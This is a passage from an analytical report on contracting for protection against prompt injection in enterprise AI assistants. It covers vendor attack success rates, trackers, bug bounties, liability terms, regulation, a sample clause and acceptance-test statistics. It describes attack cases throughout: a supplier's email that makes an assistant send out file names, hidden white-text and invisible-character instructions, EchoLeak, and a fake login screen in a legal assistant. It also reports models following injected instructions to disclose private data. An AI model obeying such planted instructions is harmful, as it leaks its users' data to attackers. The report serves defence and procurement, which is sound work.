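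An attack success rate can look negligible when measured per attempt but not when measured per scenario. In the coding test, 0.56 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third.

Some relevant results appear under headings other than prompt injection. In a test that OpenAI lists under alignment, an agent doing a browsing task could read a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, which explains part of the gap between Sol's 52 per cent and its 3.77 per cent above.

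Attack success rates also go out of date. In May 2026, VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, reported that attacks on the browser agent succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. In the July card, the rate without safeguards is the same but the rate with them is 0.08 per cent, presumably because Anthropic had changed the safeguards or was testing a different set. No Claude Cowork customer uses the configuration behind the 31.5 per cent figure, because the product always runs with probes.

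A common test would remove some of these problems. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models that includes indirect prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent, and Anthropic's models did almost as well. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst rate, 94.3 per cent. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model.

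The tracker is good at identifying weak models, because details of the set-up can't explain a gap as large as 2 to 94 per cent. It is less useful for choosing between the leaders. Google's own, longer adaptive attack succeeded in about a third of its scenarios against the same Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan pays for the public tests, controls the findings and releases the results for others to examine, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. The tracker compares models, not the filters and permissions that application vendors build around them.

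### What application vendors leave out

Many business assistants come from application vendors that rent a model from its developer. The developer's score applies only to the developer's own set-up, but a vendor can quote it as if it described the vendor's product. Anthropic's zero in the browser test, for instance, is for Claude Cowork with auto mode on. A vendor that calls the same model from its own software may have neither the probes nor the classifier.

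Even a product page that names its model can be too vague, because "GPT-6" could mean either Sol or Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol resisted 97.13 per cent of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent. If both figures are right and the tests were the same, nearly 14 times as many attacks succeed against Sol.

To judge the risk of the supplier's-email attack, a buyer would need to know which parts of an email the vendor marks as untrusted, what the product does when a detector flags one, how often the detector flags harmless mail, and whether the vendor repeats its tests when it changes models. Application vendors seldom publish these details. They have some reason to withhold exact markers and thresholds, because these would help an attacker. But they could publish an attack success rate and the number of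 attempts while revealing very little about how to get past the defence.

### Bug bounties and CVE records

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. Google includes indirect prompt injection in its bounty programme for AI products and also invites researchers to attack features before release. Anthropic has run live bounties in which participants attacked its newest model through several kinds of product, and it published the results in earlier system cards. When it released the Opus 5 system card, it was still setting up the bounty for that model.

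A programme's rules determine which injections count. Microsoft counts only those with a security impact, and Google declined to fix the invisible-character attack that FireTail reported. A false invoice amount in a summary could therefore fall outside a programme that covers injection, even if an employee then paid the wrong sum.

CVE records are entries in a public catalogue of security flaws, which includes EchoLeak. They suit a specific fault, such as a filter that misses one way of writing a link, much better than a model's general tendency to follow injected text, because no patch removes that tendency and the affected version may change every few weeks. Vendors can also repair flaws in their own cloud services without publishing a record.

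A lack of prompt injection CVEs is weak evidence that a product is safe, because it may be that nobody has examined the product or that the vendor does not publish such flaws. One or two well-documented CVEs with quick fixes at least show that outsiders test the product and that the vendor responds to their reports.

### What standard terms promise

Many businesses still buy AI agents under contracts written for passive software that a person controls, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance. The briefing does not state how many contracts its conclusions are based on, so it is best read as lawyers' account of what they usually see.

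Suppose the injection in the supplier's email makes a company's assistant send out a list of file names, and a rival learns from it of a planned takeover. The company pays €40,000 a year for the assistant and loses €1.5 million on the deal. To recover money from the vendor, it needs to show that the vendor broke a promise. Vendors usually provide the software "as is", so they don't promise that it will be accurate, reliable or fit for a particular purpose. Many also tell customers not to rely on the output, and Clifford Chance considers that such terms extend to an agent's actions. The vendor may not have broken any promise unless the contract has a security commitment that covers the failed safeguard.

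If the company proves a breach, it must still show that the contract covers its kind of loss. Most technology contracts exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, which are the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. A cap also typically limits the vendor's total liability to the fees the customer has paid. If the cap here is one year's fees, the company can recover at most €40,000, less than 3 per cent of its loss.

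An injection can also harm outsiders, for example if the assistant discloses a job applicant's personal data and the applicant sues the company. An indemnity is a promise to cover such claims, but the indemnities in standard contracts are narrow and mostly concern intellectual property, such as a claim that the software infringes a patent or copyright. They do not normally cover an agent's actions, and many contracts exclude liability for outsiders' claims altogether. Some countries' laws stop vendors from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and protect certain consumer and data protection rights, but these limits would not help much with a lost takeover deal.

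After a prompt injection, a customer may not be able to establish what happened. Clifford Chance notes that older contracts often give customers no right to an agent's logs or to the vendor's help in an investigation. The important evidence is the original email, the text the model received and the tool calls that followed, and the vendor may hold all of it. The customer still has to explain the incident to regulators and to anyone whose data has leaked.

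Some vendors have begun to write AI-specific terms. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes or summarises clauses from several vendors. PromptArmor sells alerts about such changes, so it has an interest in finding alarming examples. Its list is evidence that these clauses exist but doesn't show that they are typical. A signed contract may also override the published terms.

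Docker, which makes tools for software developers, has one of the broadest clauses on the list. It disclaims liability for "any action taken, Output generated, or omission by an AI Agent", whether or not anyone authorised or could have foreseen the action. The clause as quoted would therefore cover actions caused by prompt injection, which the customer by definition did not authorise. Docker also requires customers to defend and indemnify it against third parties' claims over what an agent did.

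Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, accepts more responsibility. On PromptArmor's reading, Splunk remains liable for defects in its AI features, gross negligence or misconduct, and breaches of its explicit obligations. But customers must review and approve the AI's actions, and indemnify Splunk for claims arising from misuse, wrong settings or failure to provide that oversight.

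The outcome of an injection claim against Splunk could depend on whether following an injected instruction is a defect. A customer would argue that a product is defective if it follows instructions in a stranger's email. A vendor could reply that every current language model has this weakness, and point to the public warnings from the NCSC and the model developers. If an employee had approved the harmful action, the vendor could also argue that the customer's own oversight had failed.

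In other clauses, application vendors disclaim liability for the material that carries injections. LexisNexis, a legal information company, disclaims liability for harm from relying on web content its AI retrieves. ElevenLabs, which sells tools for generating speech and video, disclaims liability for the output of outside providers. PromptArmor notes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are a major part of ElevenLabs' service. A customer harmed through one of those models would have no claim against ElevenLabs under these terms, and probably has no contract with the model's developer.

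A company can also become liable to the owner of a website its agent visits. JPMorgan Chase holds whoever deploys an agent on its site responsible for the agent's errors, even if the agent exceeds its authority. If an injection on another page made an agent misuse the company's bank account, the bank could hold the company responsible. The company's contract with the agent's vendor might then prevent it from passing the cost on.

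### What public rules add

Public rules could fill some of these gaps, but none of the main ones sets a limit on how often injections may succeed.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | Names prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody by itself; companies adopt it voluntarily | Published in January 2026 | Yes, as an example of a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | No |
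| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some other companies in the supply chain | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | No |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts | To new purchases since autumn 2025 | No |

ETSI, a European standards organisation, based its standard on a British code of practice. It covers AI systems from design to retirement. Under the standard, developers and operators should design systems to withstand hostile inputs, give systems only the permissions they need, and test them before release. A vendor can meet these requirements with a weak detector, because the standard sets no minimum score for resisting attacks. It is mainly useful to buyers as a shared list of practices that a contract can refer to.

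Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance. It lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The latter description fits many prompt injections, although lawmakers wrote it with older attacks on image and text classifiers in mind. A tool that scores CVs would normally be high-risk, so its provider will have to deal with instructions that an applicant hides in a CV. An assistant that summarises ordinary business email would not normally be high-risk. The EU originally planned to apply the high-risk duties from August 2026 but has postponed them.

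The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for damage from a defect without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. A contract cannot exclude this liability. An attacker's involvement does not reduce it, which matters for injection because an outsider always contributes to the harm. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. Someone whose home assistant follows an injected instruction and deletes family photographs might have a claim. The company that lost its takeover could not claim, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss or a business's leaked files.

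The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, tells US federal agencies how to buy AI. It requires contract terms that bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, protect agencies from dependence on one vendor, and let agencies monitor a system's performance and risks. An agency could ask for the monitoring terms to cover prompt injection tests. The memorandum does not apply to private buyers, but vendors that accept such terms for the government may find it harder to refuse them to other customers.

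The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may matter more than any of these for leaks of personal data. It has applied since 2018, regardless of whether a system counts as high-risk. A vendor that processes personal data for a customer must take security measures appropriate to the risk and inform the customer of a breach without undue delay. An "as is" clause does not remove these duties. The regulation requires companies to take account of the state of the art, though it does not mention prompt injection. A vendor that omits a cheap and well-known safeguard, such as deleting invisible tag characters, would find it hard to argue that its security was appropriate.

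## What can an enterprise buyer realistically require?

A buyer cannot realistically expect a useful warranty that the product is free of prompt injection. Any current language model may follow instructions in outside text, so a vendor that understands the problem will refuse to give a warranty it would breach the first time an attack succeeded. If a vendor does agree, it has either misjudged the risk or expects the rest of the contract to limit what it pays. In the takeover example, a cap of one year's fees would limit the warranty's value to €40,000 against a loss of €1.5 million, and an exclusion of lost profits could reduce that value to zero.

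Some model clauses come close to such a warranty. *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, a template that Lutz, Rubin and colleagues drafted with an American Bar Association task force, requires the vendor to warrant that using the AI will not cause loss or damage to the customer's data. It also makes the vendor liable for losses from its algorithms' unpredictable behaviour. The data warranty leaves room for dispute, because an assistant that sends out a list of file names has copied the data without losing or damaging it. Few vendors are likely to sign the template's broader warranty, which covers any harm, including economic loss, so the template works best as an opening position.

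National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends a warranty that the tool contains no known vulnerabilities. But prompt injection is a known weakness of all such tools, so a vendor can honestly give that warranty only if "vulnerability" has a narrower meaning, such as a specific fault with a security impact. The buyer should find out which meaning the vendor intends.

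Vendors used to give a more modest warranty, that software would work substantially as its documentation described, but National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Broke the Software Contract* reports that they increasingly exclude AI functions from it. OpenAI still gave this warranty in the May 2025 version of its online services agreement, which otherwise provides the services "as is". Where a contract includes the warranty, a precise description of a safeguard in the documentation can become an enforceable promise, but a statement that the product "helps protect against prompt injection" is too vague to become one.

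### Naming a technique, a result or a process

A clause can require the vendor to use a particular technique. Sheehan and Solwa (2026), in *Prompt injection*, advise legal teams to look for sanitisation, prompt shields and spotlighting when they choose a product, and a buyer could copy that list into the contract. Such a clause is easy to verify, because the vendor can show the text before and after each step. But the vendor could comply with a weak version. A pair of delimiters counts as spotlighting, although the technique's inventors advise against using them, and a detector would meet the requirement even if its threshold were so high that it hardly ever flagged anything. A named technique may also be outdated before a three-year contract ends.

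Deterministic measures suit this kind of clause better. "The assistant will not load images from outside addresses" defines the act the vendor must prevent, so it means the same thing after the vendor changes the model.

Other clauses set a result, such as a maximum attack success rate of 1 per cent. This is closer to what the buyer wants, but the number means little unless the clause also defines the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, got quite different scores in two tests that both used Gray Swan's attacks. The clause has to specify the attacks, the number of attempts, the product's settings and what counts as success. It also needs a limit on false positives, or the vendor could pass by blocking most of the mail. But once the contract specifies the test, the vendor can tune the product to it.

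A process clause sets out what the vendor must do, such as testing each major release against adaptive attacks, fixing what the tests find and telling customers about changes. *Artificial Intelligence Broke the Software Contract* describes duties to test and monitor as part of an emerging middle ground between unlimited liability and blanket disclaimers. Vendors can accept such duties more easily because they control their own conduct, and buyers can check the records. But a vendor can follow the process diligently and still sell a product that fails.

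For most buyers, a sensible contract would rely mainly on process clauses, name a few deterministic measures, and require a particular result only in an acceptance test before launch.

### Safeguards, defaults and changes

The buyer should ask the vendor to describe which content each safeguard covers, including subject lines, attachments, images and tool results, and what the product does when a detector flags something. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) suggests asking which parts of an uploaded file the vendor removes, which it marks for a person to check, and whether the customer can later find a record of those warnings.

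The vendor could give good proof by taking a harmless file, putting a different test sentence in each place where text can hide, such as a comment, a metadata field or a line of white text, and showing which sentences reach the model. The vendor has reason to keep exact markers and detector thresholds secret, but not the kinds of content a safeguard covers. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends holding the vendor to the safeguards the buyer reviewed before signing, or to substantially similar ones. The buyer can do this by attaching a description of those safeguards to the contract.

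**Safe defaults.** The main safeguards should be on from the first day, and connectors and tools that send data should stay off until an administrator enables them. Tools the vendor adds later should also stay off until then. The buyer can check this in a new test account and keep an export of the settings. A vendor with thousands of customers will probably say it cannot change its defaults for one of them. The buyer can then ask the vendor to apply the agreed settings to the buyer's own account.

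The buyer should also check whether a safeguard is still in preview, as spotlighting was in Azure in June 2026. OpenAI, for example, accepts no liability for preview features under its services agreement and does not put them through the same security measures and audits as the rest of the service.

**Notice of changes.** A new model or filter can invalidate earlier tests. Under OpenAI's agreement, customers receive notice of any update that materially reduces the service's functionality, and then have five business days to decide whether to leave. They can also leave if OpenAI materially weakens its security features "taken as a whole", but in that case the five days run from the update itself, and the clause does not require OpenAI to announce it. A customer that hears about the change a week later may have lost the right to leave. Under the "taken as a whole" wording, a vendor could also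 remove one filter and argue that improvements elsewhere made up for it.

Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, raises the possibility of a transition period on the old version and a right to terminate if a change substantially affects the customer's business. A buyer could ask for 30 days' notice before the vendor replaces the main model, removes a safeguard or makes a detector less sensitive. As proof, the buyer could accept a dated change log and results from running the same injection test on the old and new versions. Vendors will object that they update filters constantly and sometimes have to act within hours. The notice clause can therefore exempt routine improvements and let the vendor report urgent changes afterwards.

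### Testing and repairs

**Adaptive testing by an outside party.** OpenAI gives customers its latest independent audit reports once a year if they ask. These cover its security policies, procedures and controls, but the agreement does not mention prompt injection tests. A buyer should ask for a separate adaptive test, because defenses that stop a fixed set of attacks often fail when attackers adapt to them. The test report should include the tester's identity, the model version and settings, the number of attempts per scenario, what the attackers knew and the false positive rate.

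Buyers that want to run their own test need written permission. OpenAI forbids customers to bypass its protective measures or try to discover the system's underlying components, and an adaptive test may do both. A customer that breaks these rules loses the agreement's protection against claims for indirect losses. The vendor may worry that a test will disrupt other customers and that attackers could use the report. The buyer can avoid disruption by testing in a separate account with invented data, and the vendor can withhold the text of successful attacks and disclose only the success rates and types of attack.

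**Repair times.** *Contract Architecture* recommends putting incident response times in the service levels, which are the contract's measurable standards, such as uptime. For prompt injection, the contract should set separate deadlines for containment and repair. For example, the vendor could have one day to disable a feature that leaks data and 30 days to fix the fault. As evidence that it can meet these deadlines, the vendor could show when earlier faults were reported and fixed. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak.

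A vendor can reasonably object that no repair removes a model's general tendency to follow injected text, and that an application vendor may have to wait for the model developer. The vendor can still promise to contain the problem quickly by switching off a tool or blocking an outside address. A deadline for a full repair is more realistic for specific faults, such as a filter that misses one way of writing a link.

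### Incidents and logs

**Notice of incidents.** Many contracts require notice only when someone gains unauthorised access. In the supplier's-email attack, nobody gains such access, because the assistant uses the employee's own permissions to find the file names and send them out. The vendor could therefore argue that there was no breach. The contract should define an incident to include any case in which the assistant discloses data or takes an action because of instructions in untrusted content.

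A clause proposed by the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, offers a precedent for the deadline. The revised draft, published in June 2026, covers contracts in which a language model processes government data. According to PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting, the draft requires notice of incidents within 72 hours. A private buyer can ask for the same deadline but would have to add the wording on prompt injection.

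The vendor will rightly object that it cannot know about every successful injection, so the reporting deadline should run from when it learns of the incident. Reports of every blocked attempt would overwhelm the customer, so those attempts can go into a monthly summary. To check that the process works, the buyer can ask the vendor to handle a simulated incident.

**Logs.** To investigate the supplier's email, the company needs the email itself, the model's input, the tool calls, any detector flags and the model version. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) gives a similar list for contracts with integrators, the firms that build and connect agents for a company. It adds that the contract should set the logs' format and retention period, and preserve access to them for some time after the contract ends.

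A sample export from a test account is the best proof of what a vendor logs, because "full logging" in a sales description may mean only user names and times. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) provide only that administrators of its Enterprise product may be able to access logs and information about use. Vendors may object to the cost of storage and to revealing their system prompts, but they can remove the confidential parts of a prompt and still record which version was in use. Logs of full emails contain personal data, so the buyer should keep them no longer than an investigation is likely to need.

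### Tools, suppliers and liability

**Buyers can require the power to disable tools and connectors.** Clifford Chance says older contracts often lack the right to suspend or override an agent in real time. An administrator should be able to switch off the assistant's file search without losing the whole product. The buyer can test this by starting a long task, disabling a tool and measuring how long the assistant can still use it. OpenAI already lets customers control which third-party apps are enabled in their workspace. Vendors are more likely to resist refunding customers for features they turn off, or providing a switch for a tool that the rest of the product depends on.

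**The vendor's duties should extend to its subcontractors.** An application vendor may rent its model from one company and its detector from another. The buyer should ask for a list of these suppliers and a promise that the vendor will take responsibility for their failures as if they were its own. The GSA proposal goes further by imposing duties on suppliers that have not signed the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). It divides suppliers into four roles, each with its own duties, including the developer that trains the model and the integrator that configures it.

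The vendor will probably object that it cannot change a large developer's terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, cap liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An application vendor that accepts a higher cap with its customer would have to cover the difference. But large developers also impose written duties on others. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) bind its subcontractors, and its *Plugin terms* require app developers to report vulnerabilities and breaches promptly. A buyer can ask the vendor to show which of its supplier contracts contain similar duties.

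These duties do not normally cover connectors the customer chooses. OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim responsibility for third-party features, so the customer needs a separate contract with the connector's provider.

Buyers can ask for **a higher liability cap for data leaked through injection**. OpenAI and Anthropic both cap most liability at 12 months' fees. OpenAI's agreement also excludes indirect losses, including lost profits, unless OpenAI breaches its security measures or its duty of confidentiality. Even then, the cap applies. Anthropic's exclusion covers lost profits and lost data. The only exception to Anthropic's cap or exclusion is for indemnities, which on its side cover intellectual property claims.

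A buyer therefore has to negotiate both the cap and the exclusion. With a special cap of five times its annual fees, the company in the takeover example could recover up to €200,000, but only if the contract let it claim lost profits. It would also have to prove that the vendor broke a promise, which is another reason to describe the safeguards in the contract.

Mayer Brown notes that integration contracts often set higher liability caps, called "super caps", for certain kinds of claim. But it adds that an integrator's fees may be small compared with the harm an agent can cause, and that neither side can estimate the risk well. A vendor earning €40,000 a year has little reason to accept a possible loss of €1.5 million. It may accept a higher cap for failures it controls, such as disabling an agreed filter. Mayer Brown's general principle is that whoever can make a decision should bear more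 of the risk of its consequences. Under that principle, a buyer that connected a sensitive folder against the vendor's advice would bear more of the loss.

A vendor's insurance can show whether it could pay for losses. Lutz and colleagues' template requires cyber insurance of at least $5 million per incident and $10 million a year. The buyer should ask for the certificate and the insurer's confirmation that the policy covers losses from prompt injection even when nobody has broken into an account.

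### What vendors are likely to accept

The law firms do not report how often vendors accept each term, so the grades below are judgements. The last column gives the support for each grade, with "inference" used where the guidance and terms do not cover the point or are only indirectly relevant.

| Requirement | Likely outcome | Support |
|---|---|---|
| General description of safeguards and the content they cover | Usually obtainable | Inference from what vendors already publish |
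| Power to disable connectors | Usually obtainable | OpenAI's service terms; inference for other vendors |
| Basic activity logs | Usually obtainable on business plans | OpenAI's service terms; inference for other vendors |
| Safe defaults for the customer's account | Obtainable with bargaining power | Inference |
| Notice of model and filter changes | Obtainable with bargaining power | Walter on model changes; inference on filters |
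| Outside adaptive test | Obtainable with bargaining power | Mayer Brown on injection tests; inference on adaptive attacks |
| Containment and repair times | Obtainable with bargaining power | National Law Review on response times; inference on repair |
| Incident notice that covers injection | Obtainable with bargaining power | GSA proposal on the deadline; inference on injection |
| Detailed logs of model input and tool calls | Obtainable with bargaining power | Mayer Brown |
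| Same duties for subcontractors | Obtainable with bargaining power | GSA proposal; inference for private buyers |
| Higher cap for data leaked through injection | Obtainable with bargaining power, mainly in large deals | Clifford Chance and Mayer Brown on higher caps; inference on injection |
| Maximum attack success rate in live use | Seldom obtainable | Inference |
| Unlimited liability for an agent's actions | Seldom obtainable | Caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms |
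| Warranty of no prompt injection | Seldom obtainable, and of little value | Inference |

The GSA proposal shows that even a very large buyer meets resistance. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the agency narrowed its March draft after industry objected. The June version exempts language models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and does not require contractors to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. It was still a proposal when the law firm described it, so it is better evidence of what the government wanted than of what vendors have accepted.

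### Large buyers and click-through buyers

Clifford Chance says AI-specific warranties, higher caps and audit rights are possible in high-value or custom deals, especially if the customer pays substantial fees or has a wider relationship with the supplier. It warns that they may not be available for off-the-shelf tools. A bank that buys 50,000 licences can negotiate most of the middle group in the table, but a firm with 20 employees that accepts the standard terms online probably cannot negotiate any of it.

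For a large buyer, where a promise appears can matter as much as its wording. Under OpenAI's agreement, an order form prevails over the standard terms if they conflict. Later changes to the standard terms generally do not affect an order form that both parties have signed, although changes required by law do, and new features come with their own terms. Gouchev (2025), in *10 Critical Clauses For AI Vendor Contracts*, recommends putting AI terms in a separate addendum. The buyer should make sure the order form incorporates that addendum.

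The order form should also cover the cost of leaving. A customer that ends OpenAI's agreement early must immediately pay the rest of its minimum commitment, unless it terminates "for cause". The agreement does not specify whether weakened security counts as cause, but a large buyer can add a sentence to the order form stating that it does.

A small buyer cannot impose its own terms on OpenAI by sending them with a purchase order, because OpenAI's agreement makes such terms void. Both OpenAI and Anthropic can also make material changes to their standard terms on 30 days' notice, or faster if the law requires it.

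Small buyers can still choose between vendors. They can compare published safeguards, prefer a plan with logs and connector controls, and save a dated copy of the documentation in case they need to prove what the vendor promised. They can also send each vendor a few written questions. Even if the answers do not become part of the contract, it is useful to learn that a vendor cannot say which attachments it scans. Gouchev suggests that buyers also consider whether a vendor refuses to share liability on reasonable terms.

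A small buyer's other protection is the right to leave. Anthropic's standard terms let a customer terminate at any time, so a customer without a separate commitment can stop using the service if a safeguard disappears. A buyer who accepts a discount for a three-year commitment would give up some of that freedom.

### A sample clause for the supplier's email

The following clause addresses the attack in which a supplier's email contains a request to the assistant for file names. A lawyer would have to adapt the clause to the rest of the contract.

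> The Vendor will treat every email from outside the Customer's organisation, including its subject line and attachments, as untrusted. After the Assistant reads such an email, and for the rest of that conversation, the Vendor's software will prevent the Assistant from searching the Customer's files or loading content from outside addresses. The Assistant may send a message only after a user has approved its full text and recipients. These restrictions must not depend on a language model's judgement. If the Assistant discloses the Customer's data because of instructions in an email, the Vendor will notify the Customer within 72 hours of learning of the disclosure, even if nobody gained unauthorised access to an account. The Vendor will also supply the original email, the text the model received and the record of tool calls.

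Most of the measures in the clause are deterministic, so the buyer can test them with a harmless email. An administrator asks the assistant to summarise the email and then search for a file. If the search runs, the vendor has broken the clause, whether or not the model behaved reasonably.

The restrictions last for the whole conversation because the injected text stays in the model's input and could influence a later request. This makes the assistant less useful, since an employee who wants to compare the supplier's email with the original order would have to find the order in a separate conversation or by hand. The vendor may therefore offer the clause for only a few mailboxes, such as those of staff who work on takeovers.

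The clause would not prevent a false delivery date or a distorted summary. An employee could also approve a harmful message without reading it properly.

### An acceptance test with 300 attempts

Mayer Brown points out that a single successful test is not enough, because an agent's answers vary. It suggests acceptance tests that measure performance statistically on an agreed set of cases. For prompt injection, the buyer has to decide how many attempts to include and what it would prove if none succeeded.

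Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. Let p be the true success rate for attacks of this kind. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent. A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts. The table shows how the bound changes with the size and result of the test.

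| Independent attempts | Successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The bound applies only to the kind of attack the testers used. If all 300 emails hid their instructions in white text, the vendor could pass just by deleting white text, and the bound would not cover a polite request in visible text, an instruction in a PDF or a false invoice amount.

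It is also hard to make the trials independent. Sending the same email 300 times mostly repeats one trial, and minor rewordings are not much better. Suppose the testers make ten attempts in each of 30 different situations, and success depends entirely on the situation. They then have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

The formula does not apply to an adaptive attacker's individual attempts, because each attempt builds on earlier ones. Counting situations works better. The testers choose situations at random from an agreed set, give the attacker up to, say, 100 attempts at each, and record whether any attempt works. Zero breaches in 300 situations would put the upper bound for such an attacker near 1 per cent per situation. That could take 30,000 attempts, so many buyers will have to accept fewer situations and a higher upper bound.

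A vendor may object that allowing no successful attacks is too strict. A product with a true attack success rate of 0.1 per cent would still fail the 300-attempt test about 26 per cent of the time. The parties could instead make 473 attempts and allow one success. This gives the same upper bound of 1 per cent, and the same product would pass about 92 per cent of the time.

The buyer should also test the detector on harmless mail. If it flags none of 300 ordinary emails, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, which is too high for a company that receives thousands of emails a day. If it flags none of 3,000, the upper limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. Old emails are easy to collect, so this part of the test takes much less work than testing attacks. The contract should also require a new test when the vendor replaces the main model or a detector.

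### What the buyer must do itself

The buyer decides which mailboxes and folders the assistant can reach, and no contract can make up for careless choices. OpenAI's service terms make customers responsible for what its agent features do and share on their behalf, and require them to set appropriate limits and review the agent's actions. A company that connects every shared folder and never reviews the assistant's actions is more exposed to attack and has a weaker claim afterwards.

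Clifford Chance recommends mapping the tasks in which an agent acts and estimating the worst loss from each. In the running example, the company might find that its assistant does not need access to the takeover folder to summarise supplier emails. Removing that access disrupts no work if nobody uses it, and protects the company more reliably than a promise to pay part of the €1.5 million.

Lee and Wood advise companies to rank AI tools by what they can execute rather than what they can read. They compare three cases of hidden instructions in legal documents. In Connecticut, a litigant hid text in court filings, but the court did not use AI to read them. In Brazil, a labour court's AI system flagged an injection before the model processed it, and the court fined the two lawyers responsible. Researchers also showed that a document could make Vincent, vLex's legal research assistant, display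 a fake login screen that would have sent the user's password to an attacker. vLex fixed the flaw. Vincent was the most dangerous target because it could display whatever the model produced, so a tool like that needs tighter limits than one that returns only plain text.

Gouchev recommends writing an internal AI policy before signing the contract, so that the company knows which uses the contract has to support. The policy should name the person who can disable a connector and the people who read the vendor's alerts and change notices. If the contract gives only five business days to leave after a change, an unread notice could make the company miss the deadline. The company should also check what it has promised its own clients, since its vendor may not cover a leak for which the company is fully liable.

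Employees should confirm new payment details or unusual requests through a known phone number, because a false statement in a summary may not trigger any safeguard. Sheehan and Solwa recommend teaching staff to recognise suspicious model behaviour and preserve the relevant logs. They also recommend rehearsing incidents regularly. A rehearsal based on the supplier's email could start with a report that the assistant has sent out file names. The team would then have to disable the file search, find the original message and work out who received the names.
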